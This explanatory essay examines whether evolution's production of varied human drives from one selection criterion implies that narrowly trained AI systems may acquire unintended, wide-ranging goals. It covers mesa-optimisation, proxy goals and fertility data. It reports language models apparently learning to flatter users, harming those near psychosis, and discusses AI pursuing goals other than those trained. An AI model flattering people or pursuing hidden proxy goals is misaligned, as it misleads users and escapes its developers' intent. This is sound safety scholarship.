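# Natural selection's single criterion and the breadth of human motives: what evolution suggests about narrow training

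## The argument from evolution and its terms

The argument from evolution is an analogy used in the theory of AI safety. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring whatever left more copies of genes, yet people want food, sex, company, knowledge, status and much else, mostly without thinking about their genes. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this as a warning that engineers may train a system to score well on one measure and find that it pursues something else, perhaps many things that reach far beyond the task. If the warning holds even for systems with a small, clearly bounded job, it weakens the case for trying to make AI safe by building many limited systems instead of a general one.

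Whether it holds depends partly on evidence and partly on words, since "goal" and "narrow" each have more than one meaning in the argument.

### Selection as a filter

An animal that carries one variant of a gene may run a little faster than its neighbours, or feed its young a little longer, and so leave more descendants carrying the same variant. Over generations that variant becomes common and its rivals become rare. This process is natural selection. Its only criterion is the number of copies a variant leaves, and an animal's other qualities matter only so far as they change that number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, illustrates this in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* with an imaginary animal whose steel skin would be no advantage if it reduced the animal's reproductive capacity by 1%. Natural selection also has no foresight, because it sorts variants by consequences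 that have already happened.

Having offspring is one way for an animal to spread its genes, and helping relatives is another, because relatives carry many of the same variants. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when such help pays. His rule is that a helping trait spreads if

*rb* − *c* > 0

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in units of reproductive success, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's variants. It is one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. (It is not the overall share of DNA in common, which is very high even between a human and a chimpanzee.) The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, when someone asked if he would die for his brother, said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins.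 Either rescue comes out exactly even.

Adult red squirrels in the Yukon live alone on territories that they defend all year, so a female who nurses a neighbour's orphan does not gain a larger group by it. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, followed 2,230 litters over 19 years and found five adoptions. In one of them, a female with four young of her own took in an orphan whose relatedness to her, estimated from genetic markers, was 0.368. The published figures imply that the orphan's chance of surviving to the next spring in the enlarged litter was about 0.21, so *rb* is about 0.078. Crowding lowered the chance of survival of each of her own four young by about 0.035. She is related to each of them by one half, so *c* is about 0.070. The difference between *rb* and *c* is 0.008, barely above zero, and it would have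 been negative if she had taken in a second orphan.

That margin is thin, because selection favors the adoption only if *r* is above roughly 0.33, and the estimate of 0.368 has a standard error of 0.158. The pattern across cases is better evidence than any single calculation. All five adopters were relatives of the orphan, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. In 29 other litters, the mother died with a possible foster mother nearby, but no adoption followed. Only two of those litters had a relative within reach, and in both the calculation came out negative.

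Hamilton also used this reasoning to define a measure of an individual's success, its *inclusive fitness*. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, describes it as the number of adult offspring an animal would produce without help or harm from its neighbours, plus the effects of its own behaviour on everyone's reproduction, including its own, each multiplied by relatedness. Biologists dispute how far this quantity is well defined. The sum makes sense only if each animal's reproductive success can be divided into parts, each caused by a single individual. Birch, a philosopher of biology, concedes that real populations are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, but argues that they meet it approximately when selection is weak in a specific sense. Hamilton thought that this kind of selection was responsible for complex adaptations. An approximation is enough for the argument from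 evolution, which requires selection to have had something close to a single criterion.

### What selection favoured and what moves the animal

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler on his porch in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August, a case retold in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* (Woodford, 2016). Mayr distinguished two kinds of cause. *Proximate* causes are the physiological mechanisms that start the bird's flight and keep it going. *Ultimate* causes lie in its ancestors, which had the same heritable habit and reproduced successfully. Neither kind of explanation requires the warbler to have reproduction as a goal. The word "ultimate" led to so much confusion that Mayr later recommended "evolutionary" instead (Nesse, 2018, *Tinbergen's four questions*).

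The squirrels show how different the two answers can be. Gorrell and colleagues could estimate what an adoption does for a female's genes, but they did not know how she tells kin from strangers. They guess that she recognises the orphan by its mother, whom she knew as a neighbour. She need not have calculated any part of *rb* − *c* to adopt it.

Some biologists speak of fitness as an organism's goal. Woodford discusses Alan Grafen, who holds that selection really gives organisms a purpose, in the sense that their parts and habits fit together as if to maximise fitness. Grafen's claim is about design and leaves open what an animal wants, which is the subject of the argument from evolution.

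Writers on machine learning similarly distinguish the *outer objective*, the quantity a selection or training process uses to score what it produces, from the *inner goal*, what the resulting organism or system itself pursues. For natural selection, the outer objective is roughly inclusive fitness. For a chess program, it might be the share of games won. Hunger is a simple inner goal called a *drive*, a built-in motive that moves an animal to act without any thought of reproduction.

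The distinction owes much to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who use the terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their definition of an inner goal is stricter because they require the system to search through actions or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in without pursuing anything, and plants, in their view, follow rules of thumb that evolution has already selected. A squirrel that buries nuts out of blind compulsion has an inner goal in the looser sense but possibly not in theirs.

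They illustrate the gap between the two objectives with a maze. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and during training every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical scores, so training favours neither. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a door, or it may go just as skilfully to a red object. In the second case redness is a *proxy*, something the agent pursues for its own sake because it went along with a high score during training.

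### Who has made the argument

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who cares only about inclusive fitness. He asks why she did not make creatures with the same single concern. Such a creature would eat only because it knew that starving animals leave no young, and it would take no interest in sex with birth control. Yudkowsky thinks this creature is possible in principle, but he writes that instead "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire" (a utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them). He makes no claim about training AI in the essay. He is pleased with the result of evolution, since the alternative was a universe of efficient replicators.

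Hubinger and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning. They describe evolution as an optimising process that produced human brains, which are themselves optimisers with their own objectives. Those objectives may differ from evolution's, for example when someone decides not to have children. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny and offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen. Their case about AI rests on other considerations, the simplest of which is the red doors example.

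Evolution plays a larger part in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in September 2025. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and the companion website expands on it. The site's page *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* begins with the example of squirrels. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, and the urge grew into a compulsion, though a squirrel need not know that winter is coming. The page gives a similar account of human taste. Pleasure in sweetness could evolve more easily than pleasure tied to an idea of nutrition, and sweetness was a good enough guide to nutrition until people could manufacture sweets.

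Yudkowsky and Soares then discuss gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to improve a score. They argue that it also strengthens whichever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour, regardless of what the programmers intended. For example, training often rewarded language models for pleasing users, and the models seem to have acquired something like an impulse to flatter, which does harm when the user is close to psychosis. They conclude that an advanced AI would probably steer towards something humans would find strange and pointless.

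They predict a mismatch, but they think nobody can foresee which strange thing will result, even by studying evolution. On another page of the site, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they say that rerunning evolution from the level of the jellyfish would almost certainly not produce human values again, and they advise care with biological analogies generally.

### The argument in steps

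Put together from these texts and from the use people make of them, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection scored gene variants by one quantity, the copies they left.
2. The score depended on what organisms did and not on why they did it.
3. Selection nevertheless produced human beings, who pursue many things besides the spread of their genes, and go on pursuing them where they no longer serve it.
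4. So a single outer objective need not produce that same single inner goal. This is the *weak conclusion*.
5. Training a neural network resembles selection in the points that matter: it scores behaviour and strengthens whatever lies behind the behaviour that scores well.
6. So an AI system trained on one objective may acquire a different goal, or several.
7. Selection's objective was narrow, and the goals of its human products range widely.
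8. So training in a narrow domain may produce wide-ranging goals. This is the *strong conclusion*.

The squirrel example illustrates step 2. If one animal buries nuts from a blind urge and another buries the same nuts as part of a plan to breed in spring, natural selection favors both equally. The planner would need a much more complex brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the urge came first.

The weak conclusion is only that a mismatch is possible, and one real case is enough to show that. Many people who dislike the analogy accept this conclusion. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *natural selection vs gradient descent* remarks that a system trained on a reward will not necessarily have an explicit goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward is, and that evolution is a good illustration of this, though others would serve. Even here, there is doubt about whether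 modern humans really are a case of mismatch, and about whether a training run is more like evolution or like the learning an animal does in its lifetime.

Yudkowsky and Soares need more than the weak conclusion because they say that a mismatch is likely. But a mismatch can be likely without producing broad goals. An agent that reliably learned to chase red objects instead of doors would be certain to pursue the wrong goal, but that goal would be very narrow. The strong conclusion is about breadth, and it depends on step 7.

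### Two senses of "narrow"

Step 7 is true in one sense of "narrow", but the strong conclusion depends on a different sense. An outer objective may be a *simple criterion*, one that can be stated as a single quantity, regardless of what scoring well on it requires. A *narrow domain* is a small range of situations and skills to which selection or training is confined.

Reproduction is a simple criterion that applies across a broad domain. To leave descendants, an animal must find food, escape predators and attract a mate. In a social species, it must also keep its allies and raise helpless young among rivals. Success or failure at any of these changes the number of gene copies, so a variant that improved any of them could spread. Human motives closely match these tasks: appetite, fear, lust, loyalty, tenderness towards children and concern for standing. The situations in which selection acted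 were already this varied. Other simple criteria can also depend on many things. A company's profit is one number, but hiring, pricing, law and the weather may all affect it.

Like natural selection, training a system only on chess positions with a reward for winning applies a simple criterion, but it does so in a narrow domain of 64 squares and at most 32 pieces under fixed rules. The system may well acquire an inner goal other than winning, such as capturing queens, because captured queens usually accompanied wins in training. It could hardly acquire a desire for company this way, because the available proxies for winning are all facts about the board, and wanting company would not have improved the outcome from any training position.

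The human case alone supports the weak conclusion, but it supports the strong one much less than it seems to. It shows that a simple criterion can produce many goals in an open domain, but evidence about narrow domains has to come from cases where the domain really was narrow.

### Why this matters for narrow AI

Some researchers hope to avoid the dangers of general AI by building many separate services that each do a limited task and together do what a general system would. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this approach as task restriction, and their reasoning supports it, with reservations. They expect a trained system to become an optimiser with its own objective mainly when its environment is diverse, and they use a small model to explain why.

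Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training supplies a total of *P* bits of optimising power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Building a system that can do *x* bits of searching for itself, on the spot, uses up *f*(*x*) of that total. The remainder goes into ready-made habits, and these have to cover all *N* situations, so the power that bears on any one situation is

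(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Training that maximises this quantity will add another bit of internal search as long as installing it takes fewer than *N* bits. With only one situation, search is worth adding only if it takes fewer bits than habit, but with a thousand situations it is worth adding even if it takes up to a thousand times as many. Hubinger and colleagues say the model is a toy, but it gives a reason to expect that a narrow domain will tend to produce bundles of habits and, less often, systems with goals of their own.

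Chess is a tiny domain in one respect, because so few kinds of thing matter, and an immense one in another, because players constantly meet positions that nobody has seen before. Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play well would plausibly have to learn something like a search through future moves. They also describe a training environment with a single long maze. A program that lists every turn of that maze is longer than one that finds paths in general, so a training process that favours short programs might produce a system able to solve every maze. Restricting the domain therefore doesn't guarantee that the resulting skill will be narrow. But the general maze-solver still has a goal about mazes. The strong conclusion requires goals of a wholly different kind, and neither example gives a reason to expect them.

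The difference matters a great deal in practice to designers of narrow systems. If only the weak conclusion is true, a protein-folding system might fold proteins by the wrong standard, and testing it on proteins would have a fair chance of exposing the error. If the strong conclusion is true, the system might develop aims in the outside world, which tests on proteins could easily miss.

### Three proposed disanalogies

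Three differences between human evolution and the training of AI systems come up repeatedly in disputes over the analogy.

Human ancestors lived in an open environment, where almost anything could turn out to affect reproduction, while developers train AI systems on particular kinds of data and tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the dataset the most obvious difference between evolution and AI training. Current systems learn from synthetic problems and human-written text, not from having to find a mate or keep the trust of a band of hunter-gatherers.

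Yudkowsky notes in his essay that simple reward signals guided animals' behavior for millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences. Drives had all that time to accumulate, whereas a training run lasts weeks or months.

Natural selection had no designer to choose reproduction as the criterion, watch what sort of animal was emerging, and change the conditions when the animal looked wrong. AI developers can do all of this. For that reason, the LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, which criticises the book, argues that training a model for a particular task is closer to what breeders do than to raw natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They say developers decide which behaviour to reward but do not know what structures inside the network produce it, which puts them in the position of natural selection rather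 than that of an engineer.

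## Human drives and what selection rewarded

Biologists and psychologists have a well-developed account of how people can inherit motives that spread their ancestors' genes without inheriting any concern for genes. They agree much less about how to count these motives, and writers on AI disagree about whether the human case is a failure.

### Animals as executors of adaptations

An *adaptation* is a feature that became common because it helped earlier animals reproduce. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides did much to found evolutionary psychology, which studies the human mind as a collection of such features. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness maximizers. Selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to its current situation. The individual inherits mechanisms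 that respond to certain cues, and it keeps responding to them whether or not the response still helps.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste buds. If they steered people towards whatever would raise their fitness, someone eating too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which doesn't happen. Experiments with beavers show the same thing. According to the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water and ignore a visible leak if researchers have silenced it.

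In an earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides objected to colleagues who explained a present habit by showing that it increases a person's number of descendants today. An animal's genes are settled at conception, so its present environment cannot have shaped them. Its behaviour will suit the present only where the present resembles the past in the respects its mechanisms depend on. They trace the mistake to a similarity between selection and some mental mechanisms, both of which work by feedback. Selection makes variants with good results more common, and the mechanisms keep an animal acting until it reaches a certain state. This similarity tempts people to treat evolution's "goal" as the organism's own. Tooby and Cosmides add that people like explanations by purpose so much that even physicists talk informally about what a particle wants to do.

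The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, adds that an individual's fitness is not the number of children they have. A healthy woman who dies young in a rockfall leaves no children, but her death is not evidence against her genes. Selection occurs only where a difference in design causes a difference in reproduction. Counting someone's children is therefore a poor way to learn which traits selection gave them. It is more useful to ask what cue a drive responds to, and whether that cue was associated with reproduction in the past.

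### Sweetness, sex, care and curiosity

A liking for sweetness led human ancestors to ripe fruit and honey, which are rich in energy. The receptor on the tongue that detects sweetness responds to the shape of certain molecules, not their energy content. Sucralose, a sweetener about 600 times as sweet as table sugar, activates the same receptor but passes through the body largely unabsorbed. A person who drinks a diet cola gets the pleasure without the calories that once made it useful, and often chooses the drink for that reason.

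The gut also shapes the preference for sugar. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, showed that mice develop a preference for sugar through nerve cells that carry signals from the gut to the brainstem, even without working sweet receptors. Selection had thus favoured a second mechanism, slower than taste, and artificial sweeteners set off only taste. In people, knowledge of nutrition also sometimes overrides cravings, as the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes. Sweetness is thus a proxy for nutritional value, and both gut signals and knowledge act as checks on it.

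Sexual desire moved our ancestors to have intercourse, which led to pregnancies. Even then, sex often did not lead to conception, because a woman can conceive on only about six days of each cycle, and couples also have sex at other times and during pregnancy. Contraception makes conception much less likely, yet couples who use it still want sex, and many people use it so that they can have sex without conceiving. Where contraception is harder to get, sexual desire still leads to pregnancy more often. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) reports that unintended pregnancies remain common in high-fertility countries.

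Sperm donation is one of the easiest ways for a man to leave more copies of his genes. If men wanted what selection rewarded, they would compete to donate. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of human evolution imagines men paying their life savings for the chance, but clinics in many countries have to pay donors or appeal to their generosity.

Human infants are helpless for years, so an ancestor with no urge to feed and protect them would have left few surviving children. In the 1940s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz listed several cues that seem to trigger this urge by evoking tenderness in adults, including a large head, big eyes and round cheeks. Puppies and kittens have these features too. People feed, nurse and mourn pets that carry none of their genes, and some speak of them as their children. Ancestors who kept dogs may have gained by it, since dogs can guard a camp or help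 in a hunt, but hamsters offer no obvious comparable benefit.

Joan Silk's *Adoption and Kinship in Oceania* (1980) found that people in Pacific island societies mostly adopted the children of close relatives. Hamilton's rule can account for much of that, as it did for the Yukon squirrels. In industrial countries, many people adopt a stranger's child, whose relatedness to them is close to zero, and love it as their own. The drive is the same, but the children available for adoption are no longer mainly relatives.

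Curiosity differs from the other three because it has no fixed object. Ancestors who wanted to find out which plants were edible, where to find water in a dry season or what their neighbours intended would often have done better than those who did not. Many other animals explore too, but people enjoy finding things out whether or not the knowledge is useful. In *The Pandora Effect*, Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) left students in a room with trick pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. Although the students had nothing to gain from clicking except an end to the uncertainty, they clicked more pens when they did not know which ones would shock them than when they did.

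How much curiosity contributed to ancestral reproduction is less certain than in the other cases, because nobody can weigh the benefits of exploring against the accidents and wasted time. But curiosity can clearly lead people far from anything selection rewarded. The drive to breathe determines behaviour almost completely, while curiosity leaves each person to work out how to satisfy it with the knowledge and tools available. The same motive that once led someone to taste an unfamiliar root can lead to number theory or a probe to Saturn, without any new drive having evolved in between. Much of the variety in what people pursue must come from a few open-ended drives like this one, combined with learning and culture.

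### How many motives there are

Published lists of human motives differ in length because their compilers used different criteria. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp looked for brain circuits, stimulating regions deep in animals' brains and noting which ones reliably set off a whole pattern of emotional behaviour. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) he described seven systems that he believed all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. Seeking covers exploration and eager anticipation generally, including curiosity. Hunger and the pleasure of sweetness are not on the list because Panksepp classed them as bodily and sensory feelings rather than emotions.

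In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) revised the pyramid that the psychologist Abraham Maslow had proposed in the 1940s, sorting motives by the problem each one solved for our ancestors. Their seven motives are immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and parenting. They removed self-actualization, the wish to fulfil one's talents, which Maslow had put at the top, arguing that artistic and intellectual achievement largely serves the pursuit of status and mates. Curiosity has no level of its own, and sexual desire is spread over two.

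The equal totals are a coincidence. Fear corresponds to self-protection, care to parenting, lust to finding a mate, and panic, which Panksepp connected with separation from companions, roughly to affiliation. The other three entries on each list have no close counterpart, so a combined list would have about ten. Even a single research group can arrive at more than one number. In *Individual Differences in Fundamental Social Motives*, Neel, Kenrick and colleagues (2016) wrote a questionnaire to measure seven social motives, including avoiding disease and caring for kin. The answers formed eleven scales because, for example, some people who care a great deal about keeping a partner do not worry much about a break-up.

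The primatologist Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species comes from one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, applied in different circumstances. He thought that truly universal traits would "run to single figures at most" and would resemble basic needs such as warmth, food and procreation. Tooby and Cosmides quoted him at the start of their 1990 paper but disagreed, because they expected a specialised mechanism for each kind of situation that our ancestors met repeatedly. On their view, the list of universal traits could be very long.

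The number of human motives depends on where the person classifying them draws the lines, so no fact about the brain settles whether it is seven, eleven or a hundred. The argument from evolution needs only the weaker claims that there are several motives and that they concern very different things, and both hold on every list. None of the lists includes a motive to spread one's genes. The nearest entry is parenting, which is one among many.

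### An old and changing set of tests

Most human motives are older than our species. Humans inherited hunger, fear and maternal care from animals with no language and very little foresight. The roundworm *C. elegans*, whose lineage split from ours more than 500 million years ago, changes how it searches for food when it is hungry. Fish, reptiles, birds and mammals all freeze or flee at signs of a predator, and their common ancestor lived more than 400 million years ago. All living mammals feed their young on milk, so their last common ancestor, more than 160 million years ago, almost certainly did too. The oldest known fossils of our own species are about 300,000 years old.

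Tooby and Cosmides explain why this inheritance is easy to overlook. Once a useful variant has spread to every member of a species, no heritable variation remains in that trait for selection to act on, and geneticists' methods for observing selection can no longer detect it. Nearly all of the complex design in any organism comes from selection that acted over some four billion years and finished long ago. A motive shared by all healthy people is therefore likely to be very old, and studies of how living people differ will reveal little about where it came from.

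Over evolutionary time, the traits that helped an animal reproduce kept changing. In England, for example, most peppered moths were pale until soot darkened the places where they rested. Birds then caught fewer of the dark moths, which became common. When the air grew cleaner, the pale moths returned. Behaviour can change in the same way. Our ancestors were at different times fish, small nocturnal mammals, tree-dwelling fruit eaters and upright hunters who lived in groups and cooked their food. A variant that improved the sense of smell could help an early mammal, but one for reading another person's intentions would have been useless to it. Some traits that earlier conditions favoured disappeared, but many persisted because they still helped or because nothing replaced them, and later conditions added others.

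Natural selection's criterion, leaving offspring, never changed, but what an animal had to do to meet it changed repeatedly, so human motives did not come out of one fixed test. This does not explain why an animal with several drives should outdo one whose only aim is to leave offspring. An AI system is also trained on varied material, but its developer can keep the task and the scoring the same throughout.

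### Falling birth rates and selection in the present

In the 1960s the average woman worldwide had around five children. *Fertility Rate, Total for the World*, a World Bank series published by FRED, ranges from about 4.6 to 5.3 for 1960 to 1969, and the United Nations puts the figure at 3.3 for 1990 and 2.2 for 2024. These are total fertility rates, meaning the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a single year's birth rates. A population with low mortality stays the same size in the long run at a rate of about 2.1. More than two thirds of the world's people now live in countries below that level, and the rate is under 1.0 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine.

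The United Nations expects world fertility to fall to 2.1 births per woman in 2050 and 1.8 in 2100. According to Our World in Data, the next revision of the UN estimates should appear in July 2027. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue in a 2026 study, reported in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, that world fertility may already be below replacement. They calculate that it is at most 2.19 in 2026, compared with the UN's estimate of 2.23, and that replacement requires about 2.20 at present mortality. They acknowledge that the gap of 0.01 is within the measurement error.

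This decline in birth rates does not by itself prove that people have abandoned evolution's objective, though writers on AI often cite it as proof. More children died young in the 1960s than do now, so the number who grew up to have children of their own fell by less than the number of births. Selection also depends on how well variants reproduce relative to one another, so if every family in a population halved its number of surviving children, no variant would become more or less common. Better evidence is that individuals have fewer children than they could raise and end up with fewer descendants as a result.

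Some biologists have wondered whether having fewer children really reduces the number of descendants parents leave, since parents with a small family can spend more on each child, who might then have more children. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this by following about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, together with all their descendants up to 2009. Small families raised the education and income of later generations, but they did not lead to more descendants, even after several generations, and by natural selection's criterion the parents who had fewer children did worse.

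Many people still want children even where families are small. The United Nations notes that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want and remain childless more often than they intended. Abraham reports in *Global fertility crisis* that nearly one in five people in a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14 countries expected to have no children or fewer than they would like. The wish for children competes with other wishes and with the cost of housing, and two children often satisfy it.

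Selection has continued. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They scored each person by adding up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with years of schooling. People with high scores had children later and had fewer of them, even among people with the same amount of schooling. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Icelanders became much better educated over the same period, so the decline doesn't predict how much schooling people will get. It shows that variants were still becoming more or less common because their carriers reproduced at different rates.

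At that rate, the score would take a thousand years to move by one standard deviation, while world fertility more than halved in about sixty years. If selection is gradually favouring people with a stronger wish for large families, it is working far more slowly than the changes in wealth, schooling and contraception that keep families small.

### Whether humans are misaligned with evolution

Nate Soares gives the clearest defence of the view that human drives differ from what selection rewarded. He tests the idea that people maximise inclusive fitness with a series of imagined offers. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that would lead you more efficiently to safe places with plenty of food, while leaving you just as attractive to mates. A fitness maximiser would accept at once, but hardly anyone else would. Soares grants that parents love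 their children, but says that if the children could exchange their DNA for another material and remain themselves, most parents would not think that nearly everything of value had been lost. He holds that it ought to be uncontroversial that people do not maximise inclusive fitness. He treats as separate and more disputable the claim that an AI that cared about human good only in the way people care about their genes would make a bad future.

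In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell disagrees with Soares, arguing that the only fair way to judge the result is by its score, and that the human score is extraordinary by any reasonable measure. Taking a typical great ape species as the standard of modest success, he puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above it. The United Nations (2024) estimated the world's population at 8.2 billion. Cannell argues that if growing intelligence usually broke the link between desire and reproduction, there should be remains of other species that became intelligent and then stopped breeding, but nobody has found any. He also thinks contraception is too old to be a sudden break, since devices like condoms go back at least 5,000 years. He does not see many individuals' failure to reproduce as a problem for his argument, because selection works through such failures.

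Several readers objected that selection does not reward population size. One imagined two genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it slightly lowers the reproduction of the whole species. Gene B has the opposite effects. Where the environment can support only a limited number of animals, A spreads until every member of the species has it and B disappears, even if the species then shrinks or dies out. Something similar happens with trees. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and does well at their expense, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, and each has less energy left for fruit than the bushes had.

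Cannell answered that species and groups also compete, so a gene that ruins its own population eventually disappears with it. This does happen, but biologists generally think selection among individuals within a population is much stronger. As one reader noted, his point about extinct species is not strong either, because intelligence like ours may be rare. His argument does still show that any gap between human desires and selection's criterion has not so far stopped human genes from becoming enormously numerous.

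Kaj Sotala, who writes on psychology and AI, questions whether the criterion was ever a target. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for a pale colour, starting with 100 moths that carry 120 copies of a gene variant for paleness and 80 of a variant for darkness. All the palest moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each contributes 100 sperm or eggs. The next generation receives 5,400 copies of the pale variant and 2,600 of the dark, which is 45 for each original pale copy and 32.5 for each original dark one. Those two numbers are the variants' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured each variant, but he was trying to produce pale moths, not to increase fitness. Sotala says that natural selection should be described in the same way. It favoured particular traits, different ones at different times, and fitness measures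 how strongly it favoured each of them.

He concludes that people still do what selection shaped them to do. They were selected to want sex and children, to protect their children, and to want much else, and they weigh these desires against one another as circumstances change. People have limited the number of their children for a very long time. During fieldwork among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, the anthropologists Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded 141 births, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have the burden of carrying small children, generally have fewer children than farmers, who can soon put children to work.

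The moth-breeding example leaves out that a breeder can choose pale or dark moths on a whim, whereas the birds' effect on wild moths depended on how soot had changed the trees. Selection came to favour different traits because what helped moths survive and reproduce had changed. It is therefore just as accurate to say that selection favoured one thing throughout, whatever helped, as to say that it favoured many things in turn. Sotala accepts the modest form of the argument from evolution, in which a drive goes on doing what it does when its consequences change, and an AI's goals might therefore turn out badly in new circumstances. He rejects the inference that those goals are bound to drift beyond recognition.

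None of the three denies that humans have many drives, but two of their arguments would hold even if humans had only one. Soares's argument requires only some desire whose satisfaction differs from spreading genes, and sexual desire would be enough. Cannell counts people without considering their motives, although he describes the human solution as having many layers, so that some can fail without ruining the species.

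Sotala's argument bears on the claim because it offers an explanation of why humans have many drives. If each drive met a different demand in our ancestors' lives, then human motives are varied because those demands were varied, not because a single aim split into many. His critics can redescribe the process as selection by a single criterion, but that doesn't reduce the number of demands.

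## Why selection favours several drives over one desire for offspring

A small group of economists has argued that people evolved a collection of appetites, rather than a single desire for descendants, because that desire is useful only to someone who can work out what leads to descendants, which is very hard to do. Economic theory usually takes a person's utility function as given, but these economists asked where it came from. Their argument would explain why an animal that wanted only descendants, like the creature Yudkowsky imagined, might not outbreed one whose appetites sometimes lead away from reproduction.

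### Two foods

People have few children, so they cannot learn much from how many children followed each of their choices. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, treats this as a problem of small samples. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options, such as two foods. Someone who lives on food A raises two surviving children with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. On food B the probabilities are reversed. People therefore average 5/3 children on A and 4/3 on B, but nobody in the example knows this.

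A hypothetical person who has no tastes and cares only about having children tries each food once, keeps to whichever gave more children, and tosses a coin if they tie. Food A does better in 4/9 of cases, food B does better in 1/9, and they tie in the other 4/9, so the person settles on B, the worse food, a third of the time.

Now suppose the person inherits a liking for A, whose strength we measure in children. A liking worth less than one child only decides ties, which cuts the error from 1/3 to 1/9. A liking worth more than one child outweighs even a trial in which B did better, so the error disappears. People with this strong liking average 5/3 children, while the experimenters average 14/9 once they have settled on a food, a difference of about 7% per generation. If the two groups started equal in number, the first would be about twice as large as the second after ten generations and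 about a thousand times as large after a hundred.

More trials reduce the error only slowly. It is still 21% after three trials of each food, and reducing it to 1% takes more than twenty of each. No parent can have that many births. An inherited liking makes up for the shortage of trials because it reflects the results of a great many ancestors.

### Evolution as the principal

The philosopher and economist Kenneth Binmore compared this situation to a principal-agent problem in economics. The owner of a firm (the principal) wants profit but cannot watch everything the manager (the agent) does, and the manager knows far more about the daily business. The owner therefore designs a contract that gives the manager a reason to use this knowledge well. Evolution is the principal and the individual is the agent, but unlike the owner, evolution can shape what the agent wants.

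Describing selection as a designer is a metaphor, since selection doesn't design anything. The economists calculate which utility function would win, without modelling the generations in which some wants spread and others die out.

Selection could also fix behaviour directly, without giving the animal any wants, and this works well when the same situation keeps recurring. Robson and Robalino describe a forager who must decide which foods to look for and where. The effect of a varied diet on reproduction stays the same for a very long time, so selection can build in a taste for variety. The places where each food grows change too quickly to be built in, so the forager has to find them. A forager with fixed movements would search in the wrong places, and one who wanted only children would not know which foods to look for.

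### Taste as a correction for misjudgement

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reduce life to a single decision. A person can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food. Accepting leads to success, for example surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability *p*. Rejecting leads to success with probability *q*. Both probabilities vary from one situation to the next, and the person cannot see them but gets a clue about each and turns it into an estimate. Success is worth 1 to the person and failure 0. Accepting also has a value of its own, *y*, which represents a taste for eating. The person accepts if

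*y* + (estimated *p* − estimated *q*) > 0

Accepting whenever the true *p* is greater than the true *q* would be best for reproduction. People are born with different values of *y*, and the value that leads to the most successes spreads.

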